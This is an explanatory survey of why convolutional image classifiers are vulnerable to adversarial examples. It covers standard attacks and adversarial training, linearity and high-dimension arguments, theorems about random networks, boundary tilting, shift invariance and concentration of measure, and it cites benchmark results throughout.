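# Why adversarial examples exist in convolutional image classifiers

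## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though its true class has not changed. In the best-known cases, a network that labels a photograph correctly may label it an ostrich after its pixels are changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) gave the phenomenon its name. Convolutional neural networks, which took over image recognition from 2012, have this weakness, and special training reduces it but leaves much of it in place. Researchers have not settled why these networks are vulnerable.

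### The formal definition

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore a point $x$ in a space of 3,072 dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier $f$ gives $x$ its true label $y$. An adversarial example is then an image $x+\delta$ such that

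$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{3072},$$

while the true class of $x+\delta$ is still $y$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the images within that distance of $x$ make up the ε-ball around it.

The subscript $p$ identifies the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each pixel separately. The ℓ2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is ordinary Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 bound allows a few large changes or many tiny ones.

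On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which is much tighter, because a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

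No norm can guarantee that the true class stays the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under attack at 8/255. They judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels. Some had become ambiguous, and in 39% of the 727, most of the human viewers made the same wrong choice as the network. The count is rough because the judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4. Images that no longer fit their labels are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, and a benchmark that scores them as errors understates how robust networks are.

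### How a convolutional classifier works

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a network small enough to describe completely. Its input is a 28 × 28 greyscale picture of a piece of clothing. The first layer has 32 filters, each a 3 × 3 grid of weights. Each filter slides across the picture, and at each position the network multiplies each of the nine pixels under it by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge appears.

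This gives 32 maps of filter responses. The network sets negative responses to zero (an operation called ReLU) and keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which shrinks the maps to 14 × 14. A second layer of 64 filters reads small patches across all 32 maps at once and can respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. In symbols, filter $d$ computes

$$h_d(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_d + \sum_c \sum_{u,v} w_{c,d}(u,v)\, x_c(i+u,\, j+v)\Big),$$

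where $c$ runs over the incoming maps, $u$ and $v$ over the positions in the patch, and $b_d$ is a constant. After another round of shrinking, 3,136 numbers remain. The last layer is a plain linear readout: each of the ten classes gets a weighted sum of those numbers as its score, and the highest score wins. A feature, in what follows, is any quantity computed from the image that a classifier can use as evidence.

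Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss $L$, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training computes this loss on the training images, not on the rest of the ε-ball around each one. The architecture does little to constrain the loss there. For AlexNet, the large convolutional network of 2012, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each of the eight weight layers can magnify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product allows a change to grow almost 800,000-fold. Bounds this loose cannot rule out adversarial examples, but they do not prove that any exist.

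### Finding the perturbation

An attacker who has the network can reuse the machinery of training, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

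Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is large, though people can still read the digits easily. On an ImageNet photograph, a change the size of the smallest bit in the image file altered the network's label.

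The gradient changes as the image moves, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. It starts from a random point in the ε-ball and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the image back into the ball whenever a step has left it. For an ℓ∞ budget, that means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

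PGD became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that methods relying on gradients alone were unlikely to do much better. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, but it cannot rule out an isolated point with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it.

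### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

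Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from their one-step attack, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, so the benefit came from the choice of perturbation rather than from merely altering the images. At larger perturbation budgets, however, Mądry's team found that a network trained on the one-step attack fits the narrow set of perturbations that the attack produces and gains no resistance to PGD.

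Training against PGD itself did work on CIFAR-10, but it lowered accuracy on clean images. A wide convolutional network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. With adversarial training, the same architecture scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Network size also mattered, since some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

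### Images and their latent causes

One family of explanations needs a way to describe how images are produced. We can write an image as $x = g(s)$, where $s$ lists the causes that produced it, such as the object, its pose, the lighting and the background. These causes are called latent because the classifier receives only $x$. The function $g$ is everything that turns a scene into pixels. Nobody can write down $g$ for the real world, but a trained image generator is a small working version of it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used one such generator, BigGAN, to build test pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. BigGAN takes a class vector and 128 other numbers and returns an image. The class vector corresponds to the object, and the other numbers correspond to how that object appears.

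The label depends on one component of $s$, the object. Causes that change the image but not the label, such as background and lighting, are style variables. A classifier performs anticausal inference, meaning that it predicts a cause (the object) from its effect (the image). An adversarial example is $g(s)+\delta$, where the attacker changes the image but not the scene. If a network's features recovered the object reliably from every image in the ε-ball, the edit would not change the prediction. Adversarial examples therefore raise the suspicion that convolutional features track something other than the causes, which coincides with them on natural images but not on images close to them.

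The 2013 paper contains a hint of this. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit in a network and found that they shared a visual theme. The images that most strongly activated random combinations of units also shared a theme. Szegedy and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that networks represent each factor of variation in a separate unit. But the test relied on looking at pictures, and a network could still represent every latent cause well in some mixture of its units. The paper also did not connect this finding to the adversarial examples in its other half.

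### The facts to explain

Spammers had been getting past linear filters since about 2004 by adding harmless words to their messages, but in 2013 it was surprising that very small changes to an image could fool networks that did so well on ordinary test images. To explain how both could be true, Szegedy's team suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" of image space. Random sampling would almost never land in a pocket, yet practically every image would be close to one, much as the rational numbers have zero total length but are found everywhere along the number line. The team offered this as a possibility and said they did not know how often such points occur.

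An explanation must account for adversarial examples near almost any input, across different networks. The 2013 experiments covered digit classifiers, AlexNet and a network trained on YouTube frames, and they found an adversarial example close to every sample tried. A few odd photographs or bad labels cannot explain this result.

The perturbations also look like noise, but random noise is nearly harmless. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and the direction usually means nothing to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the worst perturbation exactly for a simple linear model that separates 3s from 7s, and even there the pattern resembles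 neither digit. The deceptive images in the Bartoldson study are an exception, and they came from attacks on a network that was already unusually resistant.

Perturbations often transfer, meaning that one built for a given network also fools another. The clearest test in the 2013 paper used small, non-convolutional digit classifiers trained on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations just big enough to fool the first network caused an error rate of 5.9% on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise. When the perturbations were enlarged by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. A good explanation should also predict the limits of transfer. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD perturbations built on an ordinarily trained network had little effect on the adversarially trained version, which kept 86.0% accuracy. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers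 for Image Classification* (2021) reports that perturbations did not transfer in either direction between convolutional ResNets and vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention in place of convolution.

Adversarial training still helps only in part, even after years of effort. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records any lower score that a tailored attack achieves. Its CIFAR-10 table ranked the convolutional network of Bartoldson and colleagues first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The table below compares it with MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features.

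| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | the same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | the same with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

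The ImageNet row is the highest entry in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), but it deserves some caution because tailored attacks eliminated the gain from MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 and on RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They left each network slightly less robust than it had been before MeanSparse was added. Without MeanSparse, the ImageNet record was 59.56%. Swin-L is also a transformer, not a convolutional network. Reznik and colleagues report 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, which is convolutional, on a sample of 1,000 images, so about 60% is a fair summary for ImageNet. A transformer may be slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, where *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97%.

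Defended networks are also still less accurate on clean images than undefended ones. Bunzel compared 184 defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a closely related architecture, and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points for ImageNet.

A network can resist small perturbations and still categorize images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched the human answers about half the time, but the design forces this result on average, because whenever one network of a pair agrees with a person, the other must disagree. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one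 another 81.3% of the time.

A network trained only on adversarial images, each labeled with the wrong class that the attack produced, still learns to classify ordinary images far better than chance. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in stray pockets of the input space.

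## The explanation from near-linear layers and high dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too close to linear. Early guesses had instead blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. When a linear function has very many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in its output.

### The linear argument

Take a classifier that computes one score, $w\cdot x$, as a weighted sum of the pixel values and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives

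$$w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Reversing the sign of every change lowers the score instead. Each change is tiny, but they all move the score in the same direction, so their total effect grows with the number of pixels.

A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The attack then moves the score by 150,528/255, or about 590. If every input is +0.5 or −0.5, with signs unrelated to the weights, the terms of the original score mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. The attack can therefore turn a score of 194 into about −396. Random noise of 1/255 per colour value typically moves the score by only 1.5, because its effects also mostly cancel. The linear argument thus explains why a perturbation's direction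 matters so much more than its size.

In this example, the effect of the attack relative to the score also grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the same attack would move the score by 12 when the score's typical size is 28.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers favour nearly linear components because these make networks easier to train. ReLU, for example, is linear on either side of zero. If networks are nearly linear, a single step along the gradient should fool them. On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack with a fairly large perturbation budget made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of the images, with an average confidence of 96.6%. When the team moved an image of a digit steadily along the attack direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the image stayed misclassified over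 a wide range of step sizes. This pattern would not occur if adversarial examples lay in small, isolated pockets, although oversized class regions might also produce it.

The argument also suggests that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, which makes them vulnerable to changes in the same directions. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a shallow linear classifier adversarial digits built for a deep network. When both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. This is still far above chance with nine wrong classes, so similar linear weights probably account for only part of the agreement.

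*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the linearity assumption. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of image space. In the test, an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the attack direction tended to cross more region boundaries than a random direction did. The paper presents this as a refutation of the assumption. The result rules out exact linearity, but the network's output can bend slightly many times along a path and still keep roughly the same slope, which is all a one-step attack needs.

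### One gradient step on a random network

The worked example assumed that the weights are unrelated to the image. This is true of a network before training, when its weights are random, and mathematicians have proved many results about such networks.

The first results covered fully connected networks, in which each unit has its own weight for every output of the previous layer. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved that following the gradient from almost any input soon flips the output, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step is enough in two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu,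 2022) proved that one step also works in deeper networks.

Convolution makes the proof harder because the same random weights act at every position. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a result for this case. For any fixed image with values between −1 and 1 and a network with random weights, a single gradient step flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95, and the step's length has a bound that does not depend on the size of the image. If the image has $d$ values and most of them are well away from zero, its own length, ‖x‖, grows like √d, so the adversarial example is at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d. In the linear example above, ‖x‖/√d is 0.5, and a step of that length exactly cancels a score of 194. Spread over all the inputs, the step changes each by about a third of 1/255.

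Three lemmas carry the proof. Write $F(x)$ for the network's output, and let $a$ and $C$ be constants that do not depend on the image's size. With high probability:

1. The output is not large: $|F(x)| \le a$.
2. The gradient is not small: $\|\nabla F(x)\| \ge C$.
3. The gradient is nearly constant: it changes by at most $C/3$ anywhere within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$.

Suppose the output is positive. By the second and third lemmas, the slope stays at or above $2C/3$ throughout that neighbourhood. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance $2a/C$ lowers the output by at least

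$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}.$$

This is more than $a$, so the sign flips. A slightly longer calculation gives the same result for a single straight step. The third lemma is a precise version of the claim that networks are nearly linear, and proving it requires a limit on how much a convolutional layer can magnify a change. Daniely and Mehalel obtained this limit by splitting the image into spatial frequencies. Convolution acts on each frequency separately, which leaves many small random matrices that standard methods can bound.

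The assumptions exclude most networks in use. Depth must stay constant as images grow, and the activation function must be smooth, which rules out ReLU (though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to it). The number of channels, meaning the separate maps that a layer reads or produces, can at most roughly double from one layer to the next. The small clothing classifier described earlier exceeds this limit, going from 1 channel to 32 in its first layer. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must also grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of positions, but a colour image has three channels at any size.

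The constants in the proof also make the theorem's limit on the distance too loose to be useful for a real photograph. Even for one convolutional layer, they allow a step of length about 14,700, while an ImageNet-sized image with values between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 388. The theorem therefore describes only how the distance scales as images grow.

An earlier proof, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), does cover random convolutional ReLU networks, with no upper limit on width. It starts from the fact that rotating the channel values in the same way at every position makes no difference to a network with random weights. Each sign of the output therefore covers a substantial share of the rotated versions of an image. In a high-dimensional space of rotations, almost every point lies close to any set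 that large, so an image usually has a version with the opposite sign nearby. But the guaranteed distance shrinks with the number of input channels rather than the number of pixels, and with three channels the proof guarantees nothing. The argument also gives no way to find the adversarial example. Montanari and Wu raised this objection to geometric arguments of this kind, which explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why simple attacks find them so easily.

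### What survives training

For a small ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Standard initialization gives a unit with $n$ inputs weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much from layer to layer. For a single unit that reads $d$ pixels, the sum is then about $d \times 1/\sqrt{d}$, or $\sqrt{d}$. Goodfellow's version, which holds the size of the weights fixed, predicts growth proportional to $d$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that the $\sqrt{d}$ rule holds at initialization for any sequence of convolutional and fully connected ReLU layers, with almost no dependence on the architecture. The paper also studies how much of this dependence on $d$ remains after training.

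They then trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. Copying adds no information, and the networks were equally accurate at every size. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with them. Adversarial training weakened this trend and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, so the experiment tests the linear approximation where it is most accurate.

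The same networks had smaller gradients on training images than on test images, and the gap widened as training went on. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that, on inputs away from the training points, a network may behave more as it did at initialisation. If so, the theorems about random networks would still be relevant to trained networks.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that one gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d also fools two-layer ReLU networks whose weights stay very close to their starting values during training. Theorists call this lazy training, and under suitable conditions it can produce accurate classifiers. The result holds for every set of weights in the allowed neighbourhood, so adversarial training cannot help a network that stays inside it. As with the convolutional theorem, the conditions are far from practice.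 With the unspecified constants set to one, no network width satisfies them for inputs with fewer than about three million dimensions.

In their experiments on 0s and 1s from MNIST, the perturbation needed to fool the networks nevertheless shrank like 1/√d, as predicted, for images of 25 to 784 pixels. The networks misclassified fewer than 1% of clean digits. Wang and colleagues also trained networks against PGD while limiting how far each unit's weights could move. Under a tight limit, robust accuracy fell to zero, but once the weights could move slightly beyond a threshold, the networks resisted PGD completely. The weights of a convolutional network that has learned useful filters have probably moved well beyond such a limit. Robust weights may therefore exist for it, but ordinary training fails to find them, perhaps because gradient descent favours other solutions.

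### The boundary-tilting objection

Training also weakens the worked example, because it is meant to relate the weights to the images. If 50.4% of the inputs had the same sign as their weight, instead of 50%, the average score would be about 600, too high for the attack at 1/255 to reverse.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made this objection in general form. The change $w\cdot\delta$ grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score $w\cdot x$ when the weights match a pattern in the images, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this by training one linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and another at 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about 0.16 per pixel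 at both sizes.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In each 100 × 100 image, the left half is random noise and the right half is either all black or all white. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To change its output, an attacker has to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which changes the image's true class. A linear classifier with 10,000 input pixels therefore doesn't necessarily have adversarial examples.

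Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Let $b$ be the unit vector that points from one class average to the other, and let $z$ be a perpendicular direction in which the images barely vary. A linear classifier can use the weights

$$w=\cos\theta\; b+\sin\theta\; z.$$

Tilting the boundary (increasing θ) hardly affects accuracy because the images have almost no component along $z$. But if the boundary passes midway between the class averages, its distance from each is proportional to cos θ, so a steep tilt brings it very close to the data. In one of their calculations, where the variance along $z$ is a millionth of that in the other direction, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the classifications but reduces cos θ by a factor of six.

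Boundary tilting may also explain why the two enlargement experiments disagree. When Simon-Gabriel's team copied pixels, every copy in a block had the same value, so the images did not vary in directions that would make the copies differ. Ordinary training does not shrink the random weights in those directions, and an attacker can exploit them. Tanay and Griffin interpolated their digits and added noise to every pixel, so the images varied somewhat in every direction and training penalized unneeded weights. Neither team tested this explanation, but it combines parts of both accounts, since high dimension supplies the unused directions and training leaves the weights there uncontrolled. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

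Tanay and Griffin's examples use linear classifiers, but a deep network's decision boundary is curved. They also noted that the perturbations fooling linear digit classifiers are easy to see and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those fooling ImageNet networks look like faint noise. The linear model shows how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile, but it does not predict which fragile patterns a deep network will learn.

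### Whether convolution makes it worse

Fully connected networks have adversarial examples too, so convolution is not the root cause, but it could still make networks more fragile. When a network applies the same filters at every position and averages the results, its output barely depends on where a pattern appears. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) showed that this property, called shift invariance, can make networks less robust to adversarial examples.

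The simplest case has two images on a grey background, one with a white dot and one with a black dot. With grey as 0 and the dots as +1 and −1, the images are 2 apart, and a linear classifier can put its boundary halfway between them. If the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot appears, it can use only the total brightness of the image. The gap between the classes then shrinks to $2/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, or about 0.07 for a 28 × 28 image. Trained networks behaved much as this predicts. Fooling a fully connected network took an ℓ2 change of about 1, which erased the dot and left a plain grey image. Fooling a shift-invariant convolutional network took a change of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the attacked image still showed a clear white dot, which the network classified as black.

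Their cleanest test on real data used MNIST networks that differed only in how far the input wrapped around at its edges, which controls shift invariance. Networks with no wrapping kept their answer after a random shift 18% of the time, while those with full wrapping kept it 98% of the time. The more invariant networks were less robust. On ImageNet, AlexNet was less shift-invariant and more robust than the newer convolutional networks, but this is weaker evidence because AlexNet differs from them in many other ways.

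Shift invariance does not always make a network less robust. Singla and colleagues built one artificial dataset from random perpendicular vectors and another from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. On the random vectors, with 50 examples per class, the average adversarial distance was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a convolutional one. On the waves, it was 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the convolutional one. A shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so invariance adds no new directions to the class. Shifts of a random vector spread across the whole space and can bring the classes closer together.

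The team also compared two vision transformers with two convolutional ResNets, all pretrained on the same large image collection without adversarial training. The transformers were much more robust to PGD attacks. They were also somewhat less consistent under shifts, at 78% and 84% against 87% and 88% for the ResNets. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of shift invariance from that of other differences between the designs. The benchmark scores given earlier show that adversarial training nearly closes the robustness gap. Replacing convolution with attention may therefore make an undefended network harder to fool, but it has done little to improve the best robustness achieved by defended networks.

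## The explanation from the size of each class's region in image space

The linear argument depends on how a network computes its scores. Other researchers have instead studied how a classifier divides image space among its classes. If the region a network labels "cat" extends nearly everywhere in that space, every photograph of a dog is close to a point labelled "cat".

### Concentration of measure

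Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, began with an artificial task in which a network has to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search confined to the inner sphere still found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

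Errors can be this rare and still lie near almost every point because of concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional distributions. On a sphere it works as follows:

1. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so in $n$ dimensions a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 when $n$ is 500. Whichever point we call the north pole, almost the whole sphere lies close to the equator.
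2. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere. By a geometric theorem called an isoperimetric inequality, the errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap around a pole.
3. To cover 1% of the sphere, the cap must reach down to a height of about $2.33/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.10, which is almost at the equator.
4. Nearly all the other points are close to the equator too, so their average distance from the cap is only about 0.10. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer.

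In general, if a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles this distance. Gilmer's team trained 60 networks of three designs, and all of them came close to the limit while their error rates were still high enough to measure.

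The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. The team built a network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A random point has components along all 500 axes, so the wrong coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point towards the axes where they are wrong. Training on an unlimited supply of points brought all the coefficients into the range and eliminated the adversarial examples.

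### Theorems that apply to any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, whose pixel values fill a cube. Take a class whose region covers at most half of the cube, and draw an image from that class at random. The probability that the classifier either mislabels the image or gives another label to some point within an ℓ2 distance of $\varepsilon$ is at least

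$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here $U_c$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over the cube, as images of television static would be. In that case, more than 99.9% of them have such a point within a distance of 1, whatever the number of pixels. For comparison, the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube is about 55.

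*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a generator turns $d$ independent, normally distributed latent variables into an image. If moving the latent variables by a distance $t$ never changes the image by more than $Lt$, and no class covers more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images have a differently labelled image within a distance of $2L$. For images scaled to a typical length of about $\sqrt{d}$, this distance is relatively small when $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. The same reasoning applies to transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on a share $\delta$ of images, the guaranteed share of images with a perturbation that changes both answers is only $2\delta$ lower than the guaranteed share for one classifier.

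Both theorems count any change of label, even a correct one that occurs because the image has become a different object. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes such results from theorems about errors. A theorem about label changes also applies to a perfect classifier and to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small perturbations cannot fool people, natural images do not come from a smooth generator with very many latent causes. Their theorem therefore cannot explain why networks would be more fragile than people.

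### Whether natural images are spread out enough

Photographs are not spread evenly over the cube. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee once $U_c$ exceeds about 15. Just confining each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values to half of its range would raise the density by a factor of $2^{3072}$. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even for random static.

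Shafahi's team concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits by copying pixels does not change the best achievable robustness, provided that the ℓ2 budget is scaled up with the images. Ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, as in the similar experiment by Simon-Gabriel's team, but this was a result of how they were trained. Networks for CIFAR-10 were also far easier to fool than networks for digits enlarged to 56 × 56, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 values. Even on a sphere, errors need not be close to the data. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example in 100 dimensions where both classes occupy small regions and a classifier that cuts the sphere in half is robust.

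Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much concentration real datasets have. For a set $E$ of misclassified images, let $E_\varepsilon$ contain every image within $\varepsilon$ of it. The quantity they wanted is

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon) : \mu(E)\ge\alpha\},$$

where $\mu$ is the share of images in a set. This is the lowest possible error rate under attack for a classifier that already errs on a share $\alpha$ of clean images. To find an error set that expands as little as possible, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and placed all the errors outside the boxes.

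On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, an error set covering 14.2% of the images grew to 29.2% when images within that distance were added. Mądry's adversarially trained network had a slightly lower clean error rate, 12.7%, but misclassified 53.0% of images under attack. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the estimated minimum error rate under attack was 8.3%, and the real network's was 10.7%. Concentration could therefore account for most of the errors under attack on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

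The gap on CIFAR-10 has narrowed since then. Mahloujifar and colleagues also found an error set that grew from 5.9% to 18.1%, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassifies 6.3% of clean images and 26.3% under attack. The true minimum may be below 18.1%, since the search covered only sets with box-shaped gaps. But even if a favourable error set exists, there may be no training method that can produce a classifier with those errors.

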